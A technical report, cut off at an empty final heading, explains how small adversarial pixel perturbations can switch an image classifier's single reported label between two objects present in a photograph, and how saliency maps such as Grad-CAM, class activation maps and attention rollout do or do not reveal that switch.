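# Adversarial perturbations on images with several objects: choosing which object a classifier reports

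## Images with two correct labels and classifiers that report one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category from a fixed list. The classifiers that researchers study most report only one category per photograph, even when several are correct, as in a photograph of a dog beside a cat.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixels that alters a model's output, usually without altering what a person sees. Researchers have mostly used such changes to produce wrong answers, such as "airliner" for an image of a dog and a cat. An attacker can use the same technique on a multi-object image, which shows objects of at least two classes the classifier knows, to change the answer from one correct label to another. This change is called a label switch. The attacker can also try to move the bright region of a saliency map, a heat map that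 scores each part of an image by its importance for a given class.

### From pixels to one label

*Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on one way of drawing saliency maps, uses a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Both are among the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that has been the standard test of image classifiers for over a decade. This report uses a similar photograph as its example throughout.

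A classifier receives the photograph as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The thousand logits include one for boxer, one for tiger cat and one for airliner. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A clearly visible object tends to raise the logit for its class, so at this stage the logits for a dog and a cat in the same photograph can both be high.

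The next step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability:

p(dog) = exp(z(dog)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the thousand results add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the top prediction, or top-1. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

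Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a higher score for one animal lowers the other's probability. Suppose the dog has a logit of 12.0, the cat 11.8, and each of the other 998 classes 0. Softmax then assigns about 55% to the dog, 45% to the cat, and a fraction of a percent to everything else. If cropping out the cat lowers its logit to 2, the dog's probability rises to 99%, even though its own logit is still 12.0. The earlier 55% reflects how close the dog's score was to the cat's, not serious doubt about whether there is a dog. A third animal with a similar score would have reduced all three probabilities to about a third each.

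The comparison depends on a single number. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the long sum:

p(dog) / p(cat) = exp(z(dog) − z(cat))

The difference in the exponent is the margin, the logit of the leading class minus the logit of the class meant to replace it. Here the margin is 0.2, and exp(0.2) is about 55/45. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so someone who sees only "55% dog, 45% cat" cannot tell a sharp photograph of two animals from a blurry photograph of one animal that could be either.

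Training makes the competition between labels worse. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p(label), which is small when the classifier gives the labelled class a high probability. If the photograph's label is "boxer", each training step raises the dog's logit and lowers the cat's in proportion to the cat's current probability. The cat's 45% therefore counts as error, even if the cat is in plain view.

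### How many ImageNet photographs have more than one answer

Photographs with two correct labels are common in ImageNet because of how the dataset was built. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. ImageNet's creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and typed them into search engines. They then showed crowd workers grids of the results and asked them to select every image that contained the class, ignoring clutter. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. A photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat that turned up in a search for boxers would therefore get the label "boxer".

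The effort of annotation was one reason to give each image only one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimates that, for the related task of object detection, naïvely marking the presence or absence of 200 classes in 60,000 images would take 80 times the effort of annotating 150,000 images with one object each.

In 2020 several groups re-examined the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 images researchers use to measure accuracy. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected candidate labels from 19 models. Five experts labelled 256 images, and the group used those labels to choose six models whose proposals covered 97% of the correct labels. If all the models agreed with an image's original label, the group kept it. Human raters checked the remaining 24,889 images. Five raters did each task, and they saw up to eight candidate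 labels at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The group combined their votes using a statistical model that estimates each rater's error rate. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, with no label for the other 3,163.

Beyer and colleagues also studied how classifiers choose when an image has several correct labels. Among images labeled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of that year, matched it 71% of the time, and the much older VGG-16 60%. So the choice between visible objects is far from random even on unperturbed images. Classifiers learn which object tends to be labeled in the data set, and the top prediction for a crowded desk partly reflects which search term returns such photographs.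 The researchers also tested a training loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that dog and cat could both score 95%, and found slightly better accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and combined each image's original label with the top five predictions of ten models. Annotators first judged each candidate label separately. A new set of annotators then chose from the remaining candidates one label for each distinct object and a label for the main object. They found two or more objects in 2,156 images. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a different main object from the one ImageNet names. In a typical example, ImageNet labels a soldier in a *pickelhaube*, the spiked German helmet, by the helmet, while annotators choose the uniform. Every classifier's accuracy was about ten points lower on the multi-object images when scored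 against the single ImageNet label. The gap almost disappeared when the name of any object in the image counted as correct, so most of the drop came from classifiers naming a different object that was present.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the mistakes of a large model with 89.5% accuracy on the ordinary labels. They tested it on 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues (2020) had collected multiple labels. It scored 96.3%, and a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes. The title refers to a photograph with the original label "dough" that the model labelled "bagel". The panel removed 298 mistakes because the prediction was right or unclear, or because the original label was wrong. Of the remaining 378, about 40% were "major", meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. Nearly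 two thirds were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Good models still make real mistakes, but few of them come from naming the other object in the picture once the labels list both.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) later relabelled 625 of the validation set's classes, leaving out most wildlife that only specialists can tell apart. Five months after that, the same Prague laboratory had seven trained annotators draw a box around each object in all 50,000 images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8% of the images.

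| Relabelling | Images | What people judged | More than one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | up to eight proposed labels at a time, for images where models disagreed | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | the predictions of 70 models | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | one label for each distinct object | 21.6% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | every object from an ImageNet class | 37.9% |
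| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | objects that stand out at first viewing | 33.3% |

These rates differ by more than a factor of two, and much of the difference comes from how thoroughly annotators searched. Volkov and colleagues at first asked for every object to be labeled, then dropped the rule because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. They attribute their high rate to that early thoroughness. Annotators could also see model suggestions, which may have influenced their choices. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues themselves reported "approximately 29%", but as a share of only the images they re-annotated, about half of the set.

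Not all of these images resemble the dog and the cat, either. In 912 of the 16,666 images that Volkov and colleagues count as multi-label, no second box has its own label, because one object has several names (a cardigan that is also wool). That leaves 15,754 images, or 31.5% of the set, with at least two separately labelled boxes, and some of those show a thing and its part, like a keyboard and its space bar. The evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate of the share of images like the dog and the cat than somewhere between a seventh and a third.

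The same study checked which object classifiers name in these images. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models tested, gave the label of the largest object in 59% of the multi-label images. In images with a second box, it gave the label of the second-largest object 33% of the time, so size influences which object is named but does not determine it.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the validation set and collected the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. For 71%, at least one classifier named something in the picture. Guo used the labels of Volkov and colleagues as ground truth. Those labels and the 2020 labels of Beyer and colleagues agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right, so the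 exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

The 1.28 million training images come from the same procedure as the test images. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes an attempt to give them multiple labels, region by region, using a strong classifier. Training on the new labels improved accuracy. But according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), ImageNet models still typically learn from one label per image.

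### Changing the pixels on purpose

The images described so far have not been altered. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts with the set of changes that an attacker may make to an image. The most common choice limits each pixel value separately. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker may submit x + δ as long as no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. This ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The rule doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may change all 150,528 at once.

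An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier reports any label other than the original, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it reports a class the attacker chose. This distinction is clear for a photograph of one dog, but less clear if the photograph also contains a cat. An untargeted attack on "boxer" then succeeds if the classifier switches to "tiger cat", which is also a correct label, and the usual scoring would treat this the same as a switch to "airliner", which is wrong.

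Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither, but can submit images and observe the answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model, perhaps one trained on similar data, and try the result on the target. This second method, called transfer, works often enough to be a threat, though it is usually weaker than a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. A photograph of a dog and a cat complicates transfer further, because the substitute may rank the dog first when the target already ranks the cat first, and the attacker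 may not know this.

The white-box attack in that comparison was projected gradient descent (PGD), which remains a standard method. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the original or from a random point within the budget. L(xₜ, y) is the loss for label y, which grows as the classifier gives y less probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value increased slightly while the model's weights stayed fixed. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit.

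This form of the attack is untargeted, since it makes the original label less and less likely. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The fast gradient sign method, an older and cruder attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

PGD increases the classifier's loss step by step, so it could get stuck on a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from small images and does not prove the conjecture, and they acknowledge that isolated better solutions could exist.

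Now aim PGD at the cat. The loss to reduce is −log p(cat). If the other 998 classes are negligible, as in the invented example, this works out to

−log p(cat) = log(1 + exp(m))

where m is the margin, the dog's logit minus the cat's. Reducing the loss and reducing the margin are then the same thing, and the top prediction flips once m drops below zero. In the example m starts at 0.2.

Other attacks target a class that is absent from the image. In *Grad-CAM*, the network VGG-16 assigned the boxer dog in the unaltered photograph a probability of 0.40. After a perturbation aimed at "airliner", it assigned airliner more than 0.9999 and boxer 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, so airliner's logit was about 46 higher than boxer's. Anyone who glanced at the photograph would have seen that the label was wrong.

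Mądry and colleagues describe the attacker's task as taking an image of one class and finding a very similar image that the model incorrectly assigns to another. Changing the model's answer from boxer to tiger cat fits that description except for the word "incorrectly", because the photograph also contains a tiger cat. What changes, for the attacker and for whoever relies on the answer, when the target is already in the picture?

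## What it means to say that a classifier focuses on an object

A saliency map may show less sign of an attack when the target object is in the image. If an attack on a photo of a dog and a cat targets "airliner", the map for the new top prediction has no airliner to highlight, and a viewer may notice that something is wrong. If the attack targets "tiger cat", the map can highlight the real cat, which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Even then, the classifier may not have shifted its focus from the dog to the cat, and checking whether it has requires an exact definition of "focus".

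Focus is the share of a saliency map that falls on a given object, for a stated class and a stated method of drawing the map. If M(p) is the map's value at pixel p, counting negative values as zero, then

focus = (sum of M over the object's pixels) / (sum of M over all pixels)

If three quarters of a dog map's total value is on the dog, the map has a focus of 75% on the dog. The definition has to specify both the class and the method, because the same photograph has a different map for each of the 1,000 classes, and two methods can produce quite different maps for the same class.

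### Attention, saliency and removal

Ordinary use of the word "focus" does not distinguish between three quantities that can disagree: a transformer's attention weights, a saliency map, and the effect of removing part of the image.

A transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Its attention weights set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The network uses these weights before it has scored any class, so it doesn't have separate sets for the dog and the cat.

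A saliency map, as defined above, assigns parts of one class's score, or of that score's sensitivity, to regions of the image.

In a removal experiment, someone covers part of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. A saliency map is a calculation that may or may not predict that drop.

*Grad-CAM* compares its maps with such an experiment on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. An older method, guided backpropagation, reached 0.168. The paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model, which is true relative to the older method. But a correlation of 0.254 is low, so the map is still a weak guide to how covering the cat would change the classifier's output.

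Some recent work on attacks distinguishes the region associated with a prediction from an object's influence on that prediction. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a second, less prominent object to a picture to absorb part of the adversarial change. They use Grad-CAM only to illustrate which region goes with the prediction, and they measure the added object's influence by removing it and recording how the prediction changes.

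### Class activation maps

The link between a map and a score is clearest in a class activation map (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over the image. The last filter layer produces a stack of coarse grids, one for each visual pattern the network has learned. Each grid records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image, and Aₖ(cell) is the strength of pattern k in one cell.

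In the networks that Zhou and colleagues use, only two steps separate these grids from the logits. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean. A linear layer then multiplies the means by learned weights w and adds the results:

z(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · [mean over cells of Aₖ(cell)]

A mean is only a sum with a division, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Adding up the patterns inside each cell first gives

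z(c) = mean over cells of M(c, cell), where M(c, cell) = Σₖ w(c,k) · Aₖ(cell)

M is the class activation map. Each of its values is the evidence for class c in one cell, and the logit is the mean of that evidence. (Linear layers usually also add a constant for each class. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and found that this made almost no difference to accuracy.)

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common grid size is 7 by 7, or 49 cells. Take an invented photograph in which the dog map has 12 cells of value 20, all on the dog, and the cat map has 10 cells of value 23, all on the cat. Every other cell is zero. Then

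z(dog) = 12 × 20 / 49 = 240/49 = 4.90

z(cat) = 10 × 23 / 49 = 230/49 = 4.69

The margin is 10/49, or 0.20, which gives the same 55% to 45% split between dog and cat as in the earlier example.

The cat has the strongest single cell, but the classifier reports the dog because the cat covers less of the grid. The dog is larger in the picture, but the cat is the clearer example of its class, so "the classifier finds the dog more convincing" would be a poor description of this result.

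Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of a mean. This makes no difference for drawing a map, since training can absorb the factor of 49 into the weights. But it would greatly change the arithmetic above. Summing the same cells would give logits of 240 and 230, and that margin of 10 would give "dog" a probability close to 1.

The maps differ between classes on real photographs. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for the top five predictions on a picture of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. To get such maps, they replaced the last layers of existing networks and trained the networks further, which usually lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two.

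### Grad-CAM and input gradients

Grad-CAM draws a similar map without changing the network. In place of the learned weights it uses derivatives, which measure how much the logit would rise if pattern k became slightly stronger:

α(c,k) = mean over cells of ∂z(c)/∂Aₖ(cell)

Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σₖ α(c,k) · Aₖ )

ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, each derivative is w(c,k)/49, so the result is the class activation map divided by 49, with its negative cells set to zero. Many networks, such as VGG-16, have more layers between the grids and the logits. In these networks, the derivatives are only a local approximation, and the cells no longer have to add up to the logit.

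The ReLU matters for photographs with two objects because it removes negative cells, which, according to *Grad-CAM*, are likely to belong to other classes in the image. Keeping those cells raised the error at locating the labelled object from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU therefore helps to find the dog, but it also removes the places where the cat counts against the dog, which matter for learning how the two compete.

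The same paper tested whether people can tell which class a visualisation belongs to, using photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object. Forty-three crowd workers were shown visualisations and chose between the two class names. With guided backpropagation they were right 44.44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to the Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation.

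A simpler method, the input gradient, skips the grids and takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel:

M(c, p) = ∂z(c)/∂x(p)

Projected gradient descent performs nearly the same calculation, but it differentiates the loss instead of a single logit. The gradient shows which pixels would move the score most if changed slightly, and these may not be the pixels that produced the score. For example, if the score is 3·x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, although the second supplied the whole score.

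Multiplying each gradient by its input corrects this case, giving 0 and 10. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The resulting values add up to the change in the score from baseline to photograph, but they depend on the baseline chosen.

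### Attention rollout

In a typical transformer classifier, an extra vector called the class token collects information from the image patches layer by layer, and the final linear layer takes only that token as input. The token's attention weights in the last layer are an imperfect map of where in the image this information came from, because by then a position that began as a cat patch also contains information from elsewhere in the image.

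Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. For each layer they average the attention weights of its parallel "heads" into one matrix W and combine it with the identity matrix I, which represents the part of each position's content that carries over unchanged. They then multiply the layers together:

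Aₗ = 0.5·Wₗ + 0.5·I

rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the cat's position gives 40% of its attention to the dog and the rest to itself. Under rollout, its content is then 20% dog and 80% cat. The class token attends only to itself in the first layer and only to the cat's position in the second. Its final attention weights put 100% on the cat, but rollout attributes 20% of what reaches the token from the image to the dog.

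Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. Their small transformer predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and they measured each word's importance by how much the output changed when they blanked it out. These importance scores had a correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout's large gain on the first task may therefore not carry over to other models, let alone to images.

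One of their sentences resembles the dog-and-cat photograph. The model correctly chose a singular verb for the subject "article", yet rollout gave high weight to both "article" and "systems", a nearby plural noun that should not have affected the verb. Both words reached the output, but the weights did not show which one determined the verb.

This is because the rollout formula contains no class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout on vision transformers, notes that it estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class has the highest logit. Swapping the final layer's weights for "boxer" and "tiger cat" would swap the two logits but leave the rollout map unchanged. Rollout therefore has no focus in the sense defined above, because it produces no separate map for the dog to measure. *Interior interpretability with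 attention rollout* (2026) also cautions that terms like "information flow" describe the matrix product, which approximates what happens inside the network and does not follow its exact internal states.

### When the displayed map jumps

Saliency map software often shows the map for the top prediction by default, which can be badly misleading when the picture contains two objects.

Suppose each of the ten cat cells in the earlier 7 by 7 example rises from 23 to 24.1, an increase of just under 5%. The cat's logit becomes 241/49, or 4.92, and passes the dog's 4.90. The displayed map, which was entirely on the dog, is now entirely on the cat. Yet the dog map has not changed, and the cat map is almost the same. The unaltered photograph also had a cat map, but it was not displayed.

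Writing x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the change on the screen has two parts:

M(cat, x′) − M(dog, x) = [M(cat, x) − M(dog, x)] + [M(cat, x′) − M(cat, x)]

The first bracket is the difference between two maps of the unaltered photograph, so the attack does not affect it. Only the second bracket measures how the perturbation changed the evidence for the cat. To distinguish a real change from a change of display, it is therefore necessary to keep the class and the method fixed and change only the image. This means comparing the dog map before and after the attack, and doing the same for the cat map.

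A different perturbation could produce the same switch and the same displayed map while actually moving the evidence. Suppose that, besides the rise in the cat cells, half of the evidence for the dog moves to the cat cells. In the dog map, six dog cells keep the value 20, and each of the ten cat cells now has a value of 12. The total is still 240, so the dog's logit is unchanged, but the dog map's focus on the dog has fallen to 50%.

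| | Original image | Cat cells raised by 5% | Same rise, and half the dog's evidence moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | dog | cat | cat |
| Displayed map | all on the dog | all on the cat | all on the cat |
| Dog map's focus on the dog | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Cat map's focus on the cat | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Focus alone is not enough for a fair comparison here either, because it is a share and stays at 100% if every cell of the cat map doubles. The comparison also needs the raw values from before the software rescales each map to a common range of colours.

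*Grad-CAM* includes a fixed-class comparison of this kind for the photograph that its attack caused the classifier to label "airliner". The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. The paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise, but the evidence is one photograph, and the attack did not target the maps. The result can also be read less favourably, since the boxer map gave no obvious sign that the probability of "boxer" had collapsed. A map that stays in place through such a change helps locate the dog but does little to explain why the classifier no longer reports it.

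### Maps of a difference between logits

The top prediction depends on the margin, so it makes sense to draw a map of the margin itself. A map of this kind is contrastive: it explains why the classifier reports one class instead of another. For class activation maps the calculation is a subtraction, cell by cell:

M(dog − cat, cell) = M(dog, cell) − M(cat, cell)

In the example, the subtraction gives +20 in the 12 dog cells and −23 in the 10 cat cells, and the mean over the grid is the margin, 0.20. After the 5% rise, the cat cells are at −24.1 and the mean is −0.02. The label switches but the map hardly changes, which accurately reflects how small the rise was. The subtraction also cancels evidence that supports both classes equally, such as fur.

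Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) apply the idea to Grad-CAM in *DiffGradCAM*. They replace the logit z(c) in the formula with z(c) minus a baseline computed from the other classes' logits. For the baseline, they tried the mean of those logits, the maximum, and a smooth compromise between the two. They mainly wanted to resist models deliberately trained to produce misleading maps, and for that purpose they recommend the mean in most cases.

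The mean is a poor choice for a photograph of a dog and a cat, because the cat is only one of 999 competing classes. In the example, the mean baseline subtracts 23/999, or about 0.02, from each cat cell, while using the largest competing logit subtracts the full 23. Piland and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with all maps scaled from 0 to 1, the mean version differed from ordinary Grad-CAM by a mean squared error below 0.001. The version that uses the largest competitor differed by 0.03 to 0.09. They consider the close match a merit because it makes the mean version a safe replacement for Grad-CAM on ordinary models, but it also means that the mean version shows almost nothing more than Grad-CAM does about why the network scored dog above cat.

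They prefer the mean because, they argue, the largest competing logit varies a lot when there are a thousand classes, which makes the maps noisy. It is unclear whether that noise would spoil a map of two clearly visible animals, because they sampled five photographs per class and did not separately test images with two objects.

DiffGradCAM also keeps Grad-CAM's ReLU, which would turn the −23 in the cat cells into zero and leave only the +20 on the dog, as in the plain dog map. Showing the evidence for both classes requires keeping the signs or drawing a second map for cat minus dog. The order of subtraction should also stay fixed, because if the software always subtracts the runner-up from the winner, a label switch reverses every sign and the map changes abruptly again.

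### Measuring focus

Researchers have several ways to score how well a map matches an object, and they measure different things. For example, a map for the class "dog" that highlights only the dog's nose can score well by one method and poorly by another.

| Measure | What it computes | Score for a map on the nose alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | the part of the map's total that falls on the object | 100% |
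| Pointing game | whether the map's highest point lies on the object | hit |
| Overlap | how well the region above a threshold matches the object's outline or box | close to zero |
| Deletion test | how fast the score falls as someone covers the highest-rated pixels first | depends on how much the classifier uses the nose |

Focus, as defined above, is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's segmentation mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. This share should be compared with the fraction of the picture that the object covers, because a map with the same value everywhere would score 24% on a dog that covers 12 of 49 cells and 80% on a dog that fills four fifths of the picture. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is coarse enough that part of the dog's evidence falls inside the cat's mask where the two animals touch.

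The pointing game uses only the map's highest point. *Grad-CAM* reports a stricter version, in which a method must also produce a weak map for any of the model's top five classes that is absent from the picture. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for a competing method. The game is a poor measure of gradual shifts, because the dog map could lose nearly half of its evidence to the cat and still count as a hit as long as its highest point stayed on the dog.

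Measuring how much a map overlaps an object requires a threshold. Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece, while Grad-CAM uses a threshold of 15%. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 56.51% of ImageNet images failed this test. But the test also requires the right class, and VGG-16's class didn't match ImageNet's single label in 30.38% of images, so badly placed boxes account for about 26 percentage points. Some of the mismatched classes were presumably other objects in the picture. Overlap can also be low when a classifier focuses on the right object. For example, some Grad-CAM maps for "person" cover the face but not the clothes, probably because the face is the most distinctive part.

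The deletion test comes closest to measuring what the classifier uses, but when an image has two objects, the result depends on which output the tester records. Covering the cat in the 7 by 7 example, like cropping it out earlier, leaves the dog's logit unchanged but raises the dog's probability to 99%. The cat's pixels are therefore irrelevant to "dog" as measured by the logit but strong evidence against it as measured by the probability. Both results are correct, but the margin is the natural quantity to record for a label switch.

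Covering pixels also has side effects. A grey square is unusual in a photograph, and a classifier may respond to the square itself. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by filling the gap with a blurred copy of the image. In a deep network, each grid cell also responds to an area much larger than its own 32 by 32 pixels. Covering the dog can therefore change cells that lie on the cat, which the simplified example ignores.

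### Do the maps depend on the classifier at all?

A map can highlight the dog for a reason unrelated to the classifier, such as the dog's sharp outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training or classes. They proposed two tests.

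The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as these weights are replaced. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

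Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM had also helped crowd workers recognise the class in the two-object photographs, so a map can be easier to read and still contain fine detail that depends little on the trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies by the input, which leaves traces of the photograph in the map.

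Even the passing results are less clear-cut than they appear in the summary. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways, and on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

Binder and colleagues object to the weight test itself. They prove that SSIM is very low when a map is mere noise, because the noise from one network does not resemble the noise from the next. A noisy method can therefore pass without being informative, and input gradients are known to be noisy. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the lawn behind the dog, an accurate map should exclude the lawn both before and after randomisation, so some similarity is correct. In their own deletion test, guided backpropagation clearly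 beat input gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of its ranking under the sanity checks. Binder and several of his co-authors were not neutral, since they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that the weight test ranks low, but this does not affect the proof about noise.

Low similarity between maps before and after randomisation supports the conclusion that the maps depend on the model's weights, but such maps can still be wrong about which pixels matter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the maps of a new transformer, finds low similarity, and draws a stronger conclusion than the test supports, that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

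In the most relevant follow-up, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that ordinary test images make the weight test unfair. If a photograph shows one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from trained and random networks are not evidence against the method. They therefore placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that did not affect it. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

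In the examples shown, an untrained network and one not trained on the pairs gave maps that covered both pictures. After training on the pairs, the map covered only the espresso. This held for input gradients and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. The evidence is a set of example maps with no overall score, so it shows that guided backpropagation can highlight the right object but not how often it does.

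Yona and Greenfeld could recognise a correct map because they had made the baboon irrelevant. But when an ordinary classifier is given a picture of a dog and a cat, both labels are true and the network has learned both classes, so nobody knows in advance how much of the dog's score should come from the cat's side of the picture.

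## How a small perturbation switches the prediction between two objects

The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value on the difference between the dog and cat scores. Each effect is tiny, but there are about 150,000 pixel values, and an attacker can choose the changes so that they all shift the difference in the same direction. An attacker who only wants to change the label does not need to know how much of the dog score comes from the cat's side of the picture, because the gradient already includes the effect of every pixel on both scores.

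### The budget that a margin requires

The label switches once the margin m(x), the dog's logit minus the cat's, falls below zero, as long as no third class scores higher than both. Let g be the gradient of the margin, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ

To lower the margin as much as the budget ε allows, the attacker subtracts ε wherever gᵢ is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel value then contributes −ε·|gᵢ|, which gives

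m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) − ε·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The sum ‖g‖₁ is called the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The prediction switches when the right-hand side reaches zero, so the attacker needs a budget of about

ε ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₁

As an invented example, suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the gradient's 150,528 entries have a mean absolute size of 0.01, so that ‖g‖₁ is about 1,505. Closing a margin of 0.20 then requires ε = 0.20/1,505 ≈ 0.00013, or about a thirtieth of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker instead targets a class that is absent from the image and whose logit is 8 below the dog's, and the gradient has the same size, ε must be 40 times larger, or about 1.4 levels.

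People would not notice either change. The difference matters when something else restricts the attacker, such as a model that resists perturbations or a limit on which pixels the attacker can modify.

The attack works because all the small effects add up, whereas with random signs they would mostly cancel. If every entry of the gradient had the same size, random noise of strength ε would typically move the margin by about 3.9ε instead of 1,505ε. Moving it by 0.20 would take noise of about 13 levels, and half the time the noise would move the margin toward the dog.

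The size of the perturbation needed also depends on the formula's denominator, ‖g‖₁. The gradient of the margin, g, is the dog's gradient minus the cat's, and the two cancel where both logits respond to the same thing, such as fur. A dog and a cat could therefore have both a small margin and a small ‖g‖₁. In the invented example, though, ‖g‖₁ would have to be 40 times smaller before switching to the cat took as large a perturbation as switching to the absent class.

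At the budget just calculated, the classifier scores the two animals equally. An attacker who wants it to give the cat 90% needs a margin of −2.2, because exp(2.2) is about 9, or odds of 9 to 1. The margin has to fall by 2.4 instead of 0.2, which requires a perturbation of about 0.4 of a level.

### Why rounding does not prevent the switch

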